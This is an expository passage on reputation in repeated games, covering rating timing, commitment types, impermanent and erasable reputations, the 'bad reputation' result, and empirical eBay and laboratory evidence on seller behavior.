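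*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) distinguishes three changes that all look like faster interaction: a lower interest rate, a shorter time over which players hold their actions fixed, and a shorter delay before they learn the results. When players observe actions perfectly, the three changes are equivalent. When they observe actions imperfectly, a lower interest rate always increases the scope for cooperation, but the other two changes always reduce it if the interest rate is already low.

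Delaying ratings can reduce the amount an honest seller loses to mistaken punishment. Suppose the platform releases ratings in pairs, so neither the seller nor the buyers know the first rating at the time of the second sale. Buyers can then reserve punishment for pairs in which both ratings are bad. This happens to an honest seller with probability 0.01, and cheating on one of the two sales raises the probability to 0.09. To deter cheating, the penalty must be worth at least 2/0.08 = 25, or a little over four sales at the cheat's price of 1. An honest seller incurs it once in a hundred pairs on average, at an average cost of 0.25 per pair. This halves the loss per sale to about 0.125, so the seller now averages about 6.87 per sale.

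The scheme would fail if the seller saw the first rating before the second sale. After a good first rating, the pair could no longer trigger punishment, so the seller would cheat on the second sale. Dellarocas's ceiling holds because everyone in that model sees each rating before the next sale. Pooling also has a limit. With batches of four under the same all-bad rule, the penalty would have to exceed 2,500, but at δ = 0.99 the seller's entire future profit from honesty is worth only about 590.

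In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) found that delaying feedback gains little when players are patient and can shift future profits between them. Pooling results makes the evidence sharper but requires larger rewards and punishments, and the two effects almost cancel out. They contrast this with earlier work, including that of Pearce and colleagues, in which such transfers are impossible and the gains are large. A seller with one-time buyers appears to belong in that second group, since its buyers won't be in the market later to receive the profits it loses.

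### Good news, bad news and very short periods

Fudenberg and Levine studied a long-run player facing short-run players as the length of each period shrinks towards zero. The outcome depends heavily on how evidence arrives. Suppose an honest seller earns 7 a day, cheating saves it 2 a day, and complaints arrive at random, averaging 0.1 a day if the seller is honest and 0.9 a day if it cheats.

If everyone reviews the situation once a day, buyers can overlook a single complaint and punish only for two or more. An honest seller receives two or more on about one day in 200, and a cheat on nearly one day in four. The formula then gives an honest payoff of about 6.96. As the period shrinks, two complaints in the same period become so rare, even for a cheat, that punishing only for two or more no longer deters cheating. Buyers then have to punish for single complaints, and the best payoff falls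 to 6.75. It falls no further because a complaint remains nine times as likely from a cheat as from an honest seller, however short the period.

Now suppose buyers never complain but sometimes send praise, at a rate of 0.9 a day for an honest seller and 0.1 for a cheat. The only sign of cheating is a period without praise. With daily reviews, an honest seller goes without praise on 41 percent of days and a cheat on 90 percent, and the best payoff is 5.37. With hourly reviews, they go without praise in 96.3 and 99.6 percent of hours, so punishing silence would mean punishing honest sellers and cheats alike almost all the time. Once the review period is shorter than about nine hours, even an extremely patient seller can do no better than cheat.

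Evidence may also arrive as a continuously changing average of many small events, such as a satisfaction score. As the period gets shorter, the effect of cheating on the score shrinks in proportion to its length, but the noise shrinks only with the square root. If the period is a hundred times shorter, the effect is a hundred times smaller, but the noise is only ten times smaller. If cheating changes only the average and not the volatility, all honesty disappears as the period approaches zero. Faingold and Sannikov had found the same collapse in a model set directly in continuous time, whatever the interest rate.

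| How cheating shows up | Best result as periods shrink |
| --- | --- |
| More complaints | Some honesty, if cheats attract enough extra complaints |
| Less praise | No honesty |
| Lower average score, same volatility | No honesty |
| More volatile score | Close to the commitment payoff |
| Less volatile score | Some honesty, if the difference is large enough |

Fudenberg and Levine call the case of equal volatility a knife-edge, because even a slight effect of cheating on volatility can change the conclusion. This is one reason to be cautious about using the table as a forecast. Another is that the table describes a limit in which buyers can react instantly to every movement of the score, while real buyers check far less often.

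### Patience compared with information

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, give a bound that covers all these cases:

gain from cheating ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ].

Each term is an average over the course of the game. Detectability measures how much cheating changes the signals' probabilities. For a simple good-or-bad rating, it equals (β − α)²/[α(1 − α)], or about 7.1 in the example. Payoff variance matters because ratings cannot deter a seller whose profits never vary. The bound applies to every equilibrium, whether signals are public or private, and it still holds if ratings are pooled or hidden from the seller.

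The bound gets its strength from the averaging. A scheme can create very strong incentives on one sale by making the seller's whole future depend on it, but that leaves weaker incentives for honesty on the others.

Cooperation is therefore impossible when detectability per period is much smaller than the discount rate, 1 − δ. If a seller trades twice as often but evidence accumulates no faster, the information and the discount rate per period both halve, so their ratio stays the same. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore measure patience relative to the speed at which information arrives, rather than calendar time. They describe very frequent interaction as an edge case between their conditions for failure and success, where the details of the signal matter much more. Their positive result is a folk theorem for long-run players when information arrives quickly relative to discounting. It does not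 remove the ceiling for a seller with one-time buyers.

*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) extends the negative result to large groups. Cooperation is impossible in such groups if the information that monitoring can convey per player is much smaller than the discount rate. For example, a single score for a marketplace of a thousand sellers would give each seller very little reason to be honest.

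### A service called thousands of times an hour

An AI provider that answers thousands of requests an hour has a discount factor per request very close to 1. If customers could rate every answer as reliably as in the example, the provider would easily be patient enough. The loss to bad luck would still be 0.25 per request, because higher volume doesn't change α or β.

Ratings of individual requests are likely to be much rarer than that. Suppose customers rate one request in 10,000. Cheating on a single request then raises the chance of a bad rating by only 0.00008, so each bad rating has to cost the provider 25,000 to deter cheating. An honest provider earns 6 more per request than a known cheat, so it would take a little over 4,000 requests to lose that much, or about fifty minutes for a provider with 5,000 requests an hour. High volume can make up for sparse ratings, as long as customers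 leave for that long and the provider expects to stay in business.

Small differences in quality are a harder problem. Suppose the advertised model gives wrong answers 10 percent of the time and a cheaper one does so 12 percent of the time. If customers react to each wrong answer separately, the loss to bad luck is 0.10/0.02 = 5 times what the provider would save by switching models, compared with one-eighth of the saving in the main example.

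The work on timing suggests testing in large batches. Out of 10,000 test requests, the advertised model should get about 1,000 wrong and the cheaper one about 1,200. A cutoff of 1,100 errors would catch a provider that used the cheaper model throughout almost every time, and would wrongly flag an honest one in roughly one batch in 2,000. The tester has to hide the test requests and the running total until the batch is complete, because a provider that could follow the count would need to be honest only while the result was still in doubt.

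## What changes when buyers are unsure what kind of seller they face?

In the models so far, buyers know the seller is an opportunist, who is honest only when it is profitable. In most markets buyers cannot be sure of this, because some sellers would deliver out of conscience or habit even if they had nothing to gain. Economists use the term "commitment type" for a seller who behaves the same way whatever the incentives. Even a small chance that a seller is an honest commitment type can change how opportunists behave, because they can profit by imitating one.

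### A hundred sales with a known end

The idea dates from 1982 and answered a puzzle set by Reinhard Selten. A chain store has branches in many towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. A price war would hurt both the rival and the chain. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to scare off, so it won't fight. Fighting in the town before would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town. This is puzzling because fighting the first few rivals seems an obvious way to scare off the rest. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982) added a small chance that the chain is a type that fights regardless of cost. An ordinary chain then has good reason to fight early rivals, because each fight makes the next rival more afraid that the chain is that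 type.

The same argument can show why buyers would trade with a seller whom everyone knows will close after the hundredth sale. Suppose a good worth 10 to a buyer sells for 5, so the buyer pays only if delivery is at least 50 percent likely. Ratings are accurate, the seller does not discount future profits, and buyers initially believe there is a 0.01 probability that the seller is the honest type.

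An opportunist will cheat on the last sale, so the last buyer pays only if at least 50 percent sure that the seller is honest. Suppose the buyer before that is 25 percent sure. Opportunists can't always cheat this buyer in equilibrium, because a delivery would then prove the seller honest and the last buyer would certainly pay, so an opportunist would rather deliver. Nor can they always deliver, because the last buyer would then learn nothing from a delivery and refuse to pay, and the opportunist would have spent 2 on delivering for no gain. In equilibrium, an opportunist delivers a third of the time. The total chance of delivery is then 0.25 + 0.75/3 = 0.5, just enough for this buyer to pay. After a delivery, the last buyer is 50 percent sure that the seller is honest and pays 40 percent of the time, which makes the opportunist's expected gain from delivering equal to the cost.

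Each additional sale remaining halves the belief that buyers need. With seven sales left, a belief of 0.8 percent is enough, so buyers who start at 1 percent will pay. The opportunist delivers for certain when eight or more sales are left, which covers the first 93, and makes an expected total profit of 284. A seller known to be an opportunist would make nothing. If the seller planned only six sales, however, the first buyer would need a belief of about 1.6 percent, and trade would never start.

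### How long buyers can stay doubtful

These early results depended on a known last period and on a particular pair of types. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) gives a much more general argument. It is easiest to follow when later buyers can see the seller's effort even if nobody bought. For example, suppose a restaurant buys good or bad ingredients each morning, before it knows whether anyone will come, and everyone can see what it bought. Good ingredients cost 2 and a meal sells for 5.

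Let μ be the probability that buyers give to the honest type, and q the probability they give to honest effort today, by whichever type. If the restaurant then makes an honest effort, Bayes' rule changes μ to μ/q. Buyers stay away only when q is below 0.5, so each honest day on which they stay away more than doubles μ. On other honest days μ cannot fall, because q is at most 1. Starting from 0.01, six doublings bring μ to 0.64. From then on buyers expect honest effort more often than not, even if they think every opportunist will cheat. Buyers can therefore be wrongly doubtful on at most six days, since

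ln 0.01/ln 0.5 ≈ 6.6.

The doubtful days may come at any time, but they cost the restaurant most if they come first. A restaurant that is always honest loses 2 on each of those days and earns 3 on every other day, so its average payoff is at least

3δ⁶ − 2(1 − δ⁶).

This payoff is 2.71 at δ = 0.99 and approaches the commitment payoff of 3 as δ approaches 1. An opportunist could always choose to behave this way, so it must earn at least this much in every equilibrium. A 1 percent doubt about the seller's type thus rules out the payoffs close to 0 that the folk theorem allows.

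The initial probability has little effect on the number of doubtful days, which rises only to 19 when the probability is one in a million. Buyers may also think the seller could be one of many other strange types. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) stress in their survey, *Reputations in Repeated Games*, that only the probability of the type the seller imitates matters for the bound.

At δ = 0.8, though, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. The seller must also stay in business while buyers are unsure. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that when players' actions can end the game, it may end before buyers have had time to learn, so no reputation can form. For example, a bound of six empty days does not help a restaurant that runs out of money after three.

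### The catch in prepaid trade

Unlike the restaurant, most prepaid sellers reveal nothing until someone buys. If doubtful buyers stay away, a seller who would have delivered looks the same as one who would have cheated. Fudenberg and Levine recognized that their result needs modifying when players move in sequence, because buyers may be unable to tell the seller's strategies apart. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with a purchase game in which the buyer moves first. They report an equilibrium in which the seller earns nothing, even though buyers think it may be honest by nature.

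An opportunist may gain no future advantage by delivering to the first buyer. Suppose that if the seller cheats on the first sale, buyers learn that it is an opportunist and move to the honest equilibrium of the ordinary repeated game, where they pay 5 each time as long as it doesn't cheat again. If it delivers, they conclude that it is the honest type and also keep paying. The opportunist's future is equally good either way, so it cheats on the first sale and saves 2. The first buyer expects this and faces a 99 percent chance of losing 5. Each buyer would rather someone else went first, so nobody buys.

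Buyers cannot respond this way in the hundred-sale example, because a seller exposed as an opportunist can never sell again when everyone knows which sale is the last. If sales can continue indefinitely, whether a reputation can start depends on what buyers expect after a seller first cheats.

Low introductory prices avoid the problem. A buyer who sees a 1 percent chance that the seller is the honest type values the good at no less than 0.10, even if every opportunist cheats, and so will accept any lower price. Buyers then learn something whether or not the seller delivers. In an auction like Dellarocas's, the price adjusts this way automatically, because buyers who doubt the seller bid less instead of leaving. Each delivery at a price below 5 more than doubles μ, so a seller that always delivers makes at most six such sales. It loses at most 12 on them and recovers that with four sales at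 5 or more.

This is the loss that Shapiro's newcomers make on their first sale, except that here it lets buyers learn about the seller's type. The argument is compatible with Klein and Leffler's view that buyers should distrust a low price. Their buyers would lose 2.20 if the seller cheated, while a buyer who pays 0.10 has almost nothing at stake. The argument assumes that honest sellers offer introductory prices too. If only opportunists did, buyers could identify them by the discount.

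### Learning from noisy ratings

In 1992 Fudenberg and Levine extended their bound to noisy signals. One bad rating no longer rules out the honest type, and one good rating proves little, so buyers' beliefs go down as well as up. Mailath and Samuelson present a shorter proof, due to Gossner, based on how well buyers predict ratings. If the true probabilities of the possible ratings are p and buyers' predictions are q, the prediction error is

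d = Σ p ln(p/q),

a quantity known as relative entropy. When the seller always behaves like the honest type, the expected errors over all periods add up to no more than −ln μ₀, where μ₀ is the initial probability of that type. For μ₀ = 0.01 the total is 4.6.

With accurate ratings, buyers who see a 50 percent chance that the seller will be honest have a prediction error of ln 2, or 0.69. Dividing 4.6 by 0.69 gives the earlier limit of 6.6 doubtful periods. If ratings are bad 10 percent of the time after honest effort and 90 percent of the time after cheating, the same buyers expect a bad rating half the time. Their error falls to 0.37, so an honest seller should expect at most about 12 or 13 doubtful periods. If the rates are 35 and 65 percent, the limit is about 100. Noise slows learning a great deal, but the delay hardly matters to a seller who is patient enough.

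An opportunistic seller can earn more when buyers think it may be honest than when they know it is an opportunist. In Dellarocas's market, a known opportunist could earn at most 6.75, compared with a commitment payoff of 7, because buyers could expect honesty only if they punished bad ratings, even those caused by bad luck. If the seller may be an honest type, buyers have another reason to expect honesty. Once they believe the seller is that type, they can treat an occasional bad rating as bad luck and keep paying close to 9. An opportunist that imitates the honest type for long enough can therefore earn close to 7.

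In this example, "long enough" requires a very patient seller. With μ₀ = 0.01, Gossner's method guarantees the seller about 5.86 at δ = 0.99, and the guarantee passes 6.75 only when δ exceeds about 0.9993. The gain from buyers' uncertainty is much larger when ratings are unreliable. At error rates of 35 and 65 percent, a known opportunist earns 3.50, but a very patient opportunist earns close to 4.50 if buyers think the seller might be honest.

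Doubts about type also help a seller who cheats at random. At a price of 6, a known opportunist could average a profit of at most 4, even though buyers would tolerate cheating on up to 40 percent of sales. Fudenberg and colleagues note that this profit limit can disappear if buyers think the seller might be a type that cheats at random at a fixed rate. If later buyers can always see what the seller did, a very patient opportunist can earn almost 4.8 by imitating a type that delivers slightly more than 60 percent of the time. Buyers gain almost nothing from this kind of reputation.

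### Why reputations wear out

A seller with an excellent reputation is strongly tempted to exploit it. If buyers are nearly certain that the seller is honest, they put a bad rating down to luck, so cheating does little damage to its reputation. But an opportunist that cheats will, over time, get more bad ratings than an honest seller would. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that when monitoring is noisy, buyers eventually become certain that such a seller is an opportunist, so it cannot keep its reputation for honesty for ever.

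The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose buyers never find out. Then they must eventually expect the opportunist to behave just like the honest type, because otherwise ratings would tell the two apart.
2. Buyers who expect this keep paying whatever the next few ratings look like.
3. The seller eventually works out that its ratings no longer affect buyers, and starts to cheat.
4. Buyers can foresee this too, so they cannot go on expecting honesty.

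The argument depends on ratings being noisy but still informative about effort. If ratings were perfectly accurate, a single act of cheating would expose the seller, and fear of exposure could keep an opportunist honest forever. Mailath and Samuelson are reluctant to rely on that case because it has no equivalent when ratings contain any noise.

Buyers can be slow to learn a seller's type. An opportunist that cheats on one sale in twenty gets bad ratings on 14 percent of its sales, compared with 10 percent for the honest type. Buyers who start out 90 percent sure that the opportunist is the honest type need about 550 sales, on average, to become 90 percent sure that it is not.

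This slowness explains how a reputation can be valuable to a seller and still not last. The learning bound applies to the value of the seller's whole future, measured on the day it opens, and a patient seller may earn most of that value before buyers catch on. In one of Mailath and Samuelson's examples, the seller's payoff, valued at the start, is at least 1.75, compared with 1 for a known opportunist, yet the seller almost certainly ends up cheating in every period. That distant future is worth little to the seller today, but it matters more to the buyers who arrive then and to anyone studying a market whose sellers have been in business for an unknown length of time.

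### Sellers who may have changed

A reputation can last if buyers never become too sure of it. In a 1982 model by Holmström, nobody knows how talented a manager is, including the manager. The manager works hard at first because good results raise the market's estimate of that talent, and therefore future pay. As the market becomes surer of its estimate, each result changes it less, so the manager gradually stops making the extra effort.

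In 2001, Mailath and Samuelson found a similar effect in a model where the alternative to an ordinary firm is an inept one that never makes an effort. An ordinary firm therefore works to show that it is not inept. Suppose buyers expect an ordinary firm to be honest, and bad outcomes occur at the usual rates of 10 percent with effort and 90 percent without. When buyers are 50 percent sure that a firm is ordinary, the next price is 6.40 higher after a good rating than after a bad one. When they are 99 percent sure, the difference is only 0.66. If types never change and buyers respond only to their beliefs about type, the model has no pure-strategy equilibrium in which the firm ever makes an effort, because once it had fully convinced buyers that it was ordinary, it would have no reason to keep working.

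Incentives for honest effort return if a new firm may replace the current one without buyers noticing, for example after a change of management. Suppose this happens with probability 0.05 after each sale, and half of all replacements are inept. Buyers can never be more than 97.5 percent sure that the firm is not inept, and a bad rating always lowers the next price by at least 1.40. At δ = 0.99, this guarantees an equilibrium with permanent honest effort if effort costs up to about 1.05. At the usual cost of 2, such an equilibrium is not guaranteed. Mailath and Samuelson describe the result as seemingly paradoxical because a firm can benefit from its customers' constant fear that it has gone bad.

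How buyers learn about quality also matters when quality changes slowly. In a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, firms invest in quality that lasts until the next random change. If buyers learn only from breakthroughs that prove high quality, firms may invest when their reputation is low and stop when it is high. If buyers learn only from breakdowns that prove low quality, firms may invest to protect a good reputation but stop once they have lost it. Buyers then expect no investment, so the firm can't regain their trust.

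### Short records and coarse ratings

Buyers also stay uncertain if they can see only part of the seller's past. Mailath and Samuelson give a simple case of a 2011 model by Liu, in which each buyer sees exactly what the seller did in the previous period and nothing else. At least half of all sellers are honest by nature. Applied to the restaurant, the equilibrium works as follows:

| Yesterday's ingredients | What an opportunist does today | What buyers do today |
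| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Cheats | Buy |
| Bad | Is honest half the time | Buy with probability 1 − 0.4/δ |

An opportunist repeatedly builds a clean record and then uses it to cheat buyers. In the long run it makes an honest effort on only a third of days, yet at δ = 0.99 it earns about 3 on average, as much as if it were always honest. Buyers know that every opportunist with a clean record is about to cheat them, but they buy anyway because enough of the sellers with clean records are honest.

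In Liu and Skrzypacz's model, buyers see only the last K periods. An opportunistic seller waits until its whole visible record is clean, cheats, and then needs K honest periods in a row to restore the record. If K is large enough, a very patient seller gets close to its commitment payoff at every stage of this cycle. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) studies reputation when feedback is censored and finds that such cycles are unprofitable, so not every model of limited feedback produces them.

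In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022), Pei assumes that buyers see how often the seller took each action in the last K periods, but not in what order. A patient seller can then secure high returns from a reputation, however short the memory is. Buyers can even be better off with a short memory, because a longer one gives each buyer less reason to respond to cheating by staying away, although it lets more of them see each act. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) uses an even shorter record, a single bit that only the next partner sees, and works out which types of trader end up with each label.

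A platform can also hide information on purpose. In a 2011 model by Ekmekci, a rating agency sees every noisy outcome but shows buyers only the seller's current grade, chosen from a limited set. The agency lowers the grade often enough to deter cheating, but the grades contain too little information for buyers to work out the seller's type, so a patient seller can stay close to its commitment payoff forever. If buyers know that the seller is an opportunist, the agency cannot raise the seller's payoff above the usual ceiling. Record length therefore matters when buyers are unsure of the seller's type, although it made no difference to the best payoff in Dellarocas's model. A full history helps buyers at first but eventually removes the uncertainty that kept the seller honest.

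Jehiel and Samuelson (2012) drop the assumption that buyers reason perfectly about what they see. Their buyers judge a seller by its overall rate of good behavior, as if it behaved the same way at all times. A patient opportunist then builds up a good enough average and cheats whenever that average is higher than buyers require. At a price of 5, such buyers would tolerate cheating on nearly half of all sales, and the seller would earn close to 4 per period instead of 3, leaving buyers with almost none of the gains from trade. Many people seem to read an average star rating the way these buyers do.

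### Records that sellers can erase

Sellers sometimes shorten their own records by getting buyers to remove bad reviews through persuasion or threats. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, studies a firm that can erase what it did in a period at a lower cost than honest effort. Honest types never cheat or erase. Buyers see the actions that remain but not how many are missing, so they can't tell how old the firm is.

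Suppose erasing costs 0.50 in the restaurant example. An opportunist can then cheat, erase the evidence and keep its record for 0.50, instead of the 2 that honest effort costs. It will make an honest effort only if one more good day on its record raises the present value of its future profits by at least 1.50. At δ = 0.99 that value cannot exceed 450, which is what the firm would earn by cheating and erasing every day while buyers kept coming. Increases of at least 1.50 can therefore continue for at most about 300 good days, and buyers must trust the firm completely by then.

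But buyers learn too slowly for that if firms last a long time. An opportunist that erases its bad days has a shorter record with nothing bad on it. If honest restaurants stay open for 100,000 days on average, very few of them have records shorter than 300 days, so buyers suspect that any restaurant with a short record is an opportunist. Pei proves that when firms' expected lifespan is long enough, the opportunist's average payoff is close to 0 in every equilibrium, even if opportunists are only a small fraction of all firms.

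An opportunist still has an incentive to build a reputation, because with a long enough record it earns more than the commitment payoff. But it gives up nearly as much to build that record as it gains from having it. Pei also asks whether honest firms could help by committing to show less of their history, for instance only half of it. However they do this, an opportunist in a long-lived market can earn no more than it would if buyers saw no records.

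The conclusion depends on erasing a record being cheaper than honest work. It also depends on lifespan separately from patience, although reputation models usually combine the two in a single number, δ. A longer expected life normally helps a seller by giving it more to lose, but when sellers can erase their records, it also makes every newcomer look worse.

### When the wish to look honest destroys trade

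In all these models, concern for reputation pushes the seller towards behavior that buyers want, at least some of the time. In the model in Ely and Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003), it pushes the seller away from that behavior and eliminates all the gains from trade.

Mailath and Samuelson explain the idea with a doctor who sees a new patient each period. Half the patients need a heart transplant and half need only aspirin, but only the doctor can tell which. The right treatment gives both doctor and patient a payoff of 4, and the wrong one gives both a payoff of -6. An ordinary doctor therefore wants what the patient wants, so a single visit involves no moral hazard. But there is a small chance that the doctor is a bad type who gives everyone a transplant. Later patients see which treatments the doctor gave, but not whether they were right.

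A patient loses 1 on average by going to a bad doctor, so patients stay away if they are more than 80 percent sure that the doctor is bad. Bad doctors perform transplants twice as often as ordinary ones, so each transplant doubles the odds that the doctor is bad. Suppose a doctor is ordinary, but patients already think there is a 70 percent chance that the doctor is bad, and the next patient needs a transplant. If the doctor performs it, that probability rises to 82 percent and no patient ever returns. If the doctor prescribes aspirin instead, this patient is harmed and the doctor loses 6, but the prescription proves that the doctor is not the bad type, so patients keep coming. An ordinary doctor who gives enough weight to future payoffs therefore prescribes aspirin.

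Patients realize that at 70 percent even an ordinary doctor will give them aspirin whatever they need, so they stay away at that level too. The level of suspicion at which the practice fails therefore drops from 80 percent to 67 percent. A doctor just below the new limit faces the same problem, and the limit drops again, to 50 percent. After nine such steps it is below 1 percent, so nobody visits the doctor if patients start out with a 1 percent suspicion.

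The doctor would do better if past treatments were secret, because patients would then have no reason to fear that the doctor was protecting a reputation. Ely and Välimäki also show that the loss is avoidable when patients have long-run objectives. Patients who expect to return have a reason to keep visiting a doctor they suspect, because this preserves the chance of good treatment later.

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identified the conditions that produce this result. Customers must be free to stay away, and anything the seller could do to attract them must carry some risk of making the seller look like a bad type. Reputation need not do harm if customers think it likely enough that the seller is committed to the best behavior. But when all commitment types are rare, trade can still fail even if that good type is likely relative to the bad ones. Ordinary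 prepaid trade avoids the problem because delivering what the buyer paid for is never evidence of dishonesty. The danger is greater for sellers who both diagnose a problem and sell the remedy, such as doctors and mechanics, when the honest recommendation is sometimes an expensive one.

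## Do sellers in human markets behave as the models predict?

Reputation keeps sellers honest only if a good record is worth something to them and they respond when that value changes. Tadelis draws two basic predictions from the theory, that sellers with better records should attract more buyers and get higher prices, and that a seller's business should grow or shrink as its record improves or worsens. Economists have tested such predictions mostly on eBay, where a researcher sees nearly the same information about a seller as a new buyer does.

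### What a good record earns

Early studies compared prices across eBay sellers with different records. Most found that records had weak effects on price, and *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2005) found the same with a similar comparison. One likely reason is that sellers also differ in ways the data don't capture. For instance, an experienced seller may write clearer descriptions, and the comparison can't separate buyers' response to the ratings from their response to the listing.

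Resnick, Zeckhauser, Swanson and Lockwood avoided this problem with a field experiment, published in 2006, in which an established eBay seller sold identical postcards under his real name and under an assumed one. Cabral and Hortaçsu report that he earned 8 percent more with a record of 2,000 positive ratings and one negative than with a record of ten positives and no negatives.

Losing 8 percent of the price on every later sale may be enough to deter some cheating. If a good sells for 10 and honest effort costs 2, a seller who cheats would save 2 once and lose 0.80 on each later sale. The losses outweigh the saving if δ is at least 0.71, and for a very patient seller, three such losses would be enough. But the experiment compared a long good record with a short good one, so the 8 percent is closer to the initial loss that Shapiro's newcomers make than to the penalty for being caught cheating.

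Some new sellers may have built a record by buying first, since anecdotal evidence suggests that positive ratings are easier to earn by buying than by selling. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that 22 percent of laptop sellers and 38 percent of sellers of Beanie Babies, a collectible soft toy, had started out mainly as buyers. The toy sellers may also have simply been collectors, who naturally buy before they have anything to sell.

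Ratings affect the number of customers as well as the price. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, cite a finding by Anderson and Magruder that an extra half star on the review site Yelp caused restaurants to sell out 19 percentage points more often.

### Ratings compared with a lasting relationship

If later buyers can see everything a seller has done, the theory predicts that one-time buyers can discipline the seller as well as a regular customer could. *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) tested this in a laboratory with 144 students. A buyer could pay 35 cents for an item worth 50, and the seller then either shipped it at a cost of 20 or kept the money without shipping. The students took turns buying and selling, and all knew that there would be 30 rounds.

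The experiment had three markets with 48 students in each. In the "strangers" market, buyers met a new seller every time and knew nothing about that seller's past. The same was true in the "feedback" market, except that buyers saw a complete and accurate record of the seller's shipping decisions. In the "partners" market, participants dealt with the same person throughout.

| Market | How often buyers bought | How often they bought from a seller with no record |
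| --- | --- | --- |
| Strangers | 37% | 65% |
| Feedback | 56% | 77% |
| Partners | 83% | 93% |

The feedback market had 2.8 times as many completed sales as the strangers market, and the partners market had 1.8 times as many as the feedback market. With only three sessions per market, the statistical tests have limited power, and the difference in buying between the strangers and feedback markets is the least certain (p = 0.08).

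Some of the behavior fits the models well. In the feedback market, buyers bought 65 percent of the time from sellers who had shipped their most recent order and 33 percent of the time from those who hadn't. Trade collapsed in the last two rounds in both the feedback and partners markets, as the models predict if many sellers ship only to protect future sales. But some sellers shipped even when they knew they would never sell again, so money was not their only motive.

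The level of trade in the feedback market is harder to explain. A buyer needs at least a 70 percent chance of delivery to break even. Strangers shipped about 36 percent of orders. If a similar share of sellers were honest by nature, the reasoning in the hundred-sale example would apply with 70 percent in place of 50, and buyers should have bought every time until a seller had only about three of its 15 turns left. They actually bought little more than half the time.

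Bolton and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a buyer who tries an unknown seller in the feedback market produces information that mostly benefits other buyers, whereas a buyer who always deals with the same seller gets the whole benefit. In the feedback market, buying from a seller with no record returned 31 cents on average, less than the 35 cents a buyer kept by not buying. Buying from a seller who had shipped the last order returned 40 cents. Each buyer therefore did better to let someone else go first, and the same obstacle can stop a prepaid seller's reputation from starting.

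The other explanation is that buyers reacted to their own experiences with other sellers. When the current seller had shipped the last order, buyers bought about 67 percent of the time if their own last purchase had arrived, but only 58 percent of the time if it had not. A seller's honesty thus increases buyers' trust in other sellers, and dishonesty reduces it, so the individual seller receives only part of the reward for being honest. Standard models leave out this effect because they assume buyers consider only the current seller's record.

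Swapping roles every round may also have helped the partners, because a cheated buyer could soon cheat the other person back, which buyers in the feedback market could not do. The gap of 27 percentage points may therefore overstate what a regular customer adds in a market where buyers never become sellers. On the other hand, Bolton and colleagues point out that their results overestimate what a voluntary feedback system can do, because the computer recorded every decision truthfully, while real buyers often leave no rating.

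### After the first bad rating

Records of a seller's whole career can show what happens when a good reputation is damaged. Cabral and Hortaçsu collected the rating histories of 819 eBay sellers of laptops, coins and Beanie Babies. They counted neutral ratings as negative, because users seemed to read them that way, and used the number of ratings to approximate the number of sales.

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) report that sales grew by 5 percent a week before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by 8 percent a week after it. Later negatives had much less effect and arrived 25 percent faster than the first. In the paper's 2005 draft, laptop sellers with at least two negatives made an average of 93 sales before the first and only 59 more before the second.

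The fall in growth could be partly a statistical accident, because a seller is more likely to receive a first negative rating during a busy spell, and busy spells end anyway. But growth should then also have fallen around the second negative rating, and in the draft it did not. It is less clear whether buyers or sellers caused the drop, because a seller who expects fewer bids may list fewer items.

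Complaints seem to have come faster because the sellers' service got worse, not because buyers found it easier to complain about a seller whose record was already imperfect. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that buyers who left the first negative were no more critical in their other ratings than buyers who left later ones, and that sellers were no more likely to retaliate against the first. A student who read pairs of comments without knowing their order judged the second to be harsher 51 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. Buyers also gave similar reasons for the first complaint and later ones.

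Sellers with weaker records were more likely to leave the market. By January 2004, 256 of the 819 sellers had stopped selling or no longer had a valid account. Among those whose final ratings were available, 4.38 percent of the last 25 ratings were negative, compared with 1.61 percent over their whole careers. One seller had received 22,755 positive ratings and only 54 negative ones, then received 11 negatives in the last 25 sales.

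These patterns fit more than one theory:

| Pattern | Moral hazard only | Sellers' types change | Moral hazard and hidden types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales grow while the record is clean | Hard to explain | Fits | Fits |
| Growth falls after the first negative | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Later negatives come faster | Fits | Fits if the change lasts | Fits |
| Service gets worse before exit | Fits if the seller plans to leave | Fits | Fits |

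If moral hazard were the only problem, buyers would already know what kind of seller they faced, so they would have no reason to buy more as a clean record grew longer. A seller could also escape punishment by opening a new account, unless starting again put the seller at a disadvantage. Dellarocas's model also predicts that a seller becomes fully honest again once the bad rating has been replaced, but Cabral and Hortaçsu saw no return to the earlier, lower rate of complaints.

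Cabral and Hortaçsu therefore prefer explanations in which buyers learn about a seller's type. In the version with moral hazard, a bad seller imitates a good one until the first negative rating reveals its type, then stops trying. But the same pattern would appear if sellers never chose their level of effort. They give the example of a seller who has to move farther from a shipping station. Deliveries slow down, complaints increase and sales fall, though the seller's incentives haven't affected the service.

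The bad service before exit can be explained in the same two ways. Some sellers probably decided to leave and then exploited their reputations by serving customers badly. Others may have fallen ill or run out of money, served customers badly as a result, and then given up. The rating histories cannot distinguish these cases. The sample also misses any seller who received an early complaint and left before the study began, so the sellers in it may have coped with complaints unusually well.

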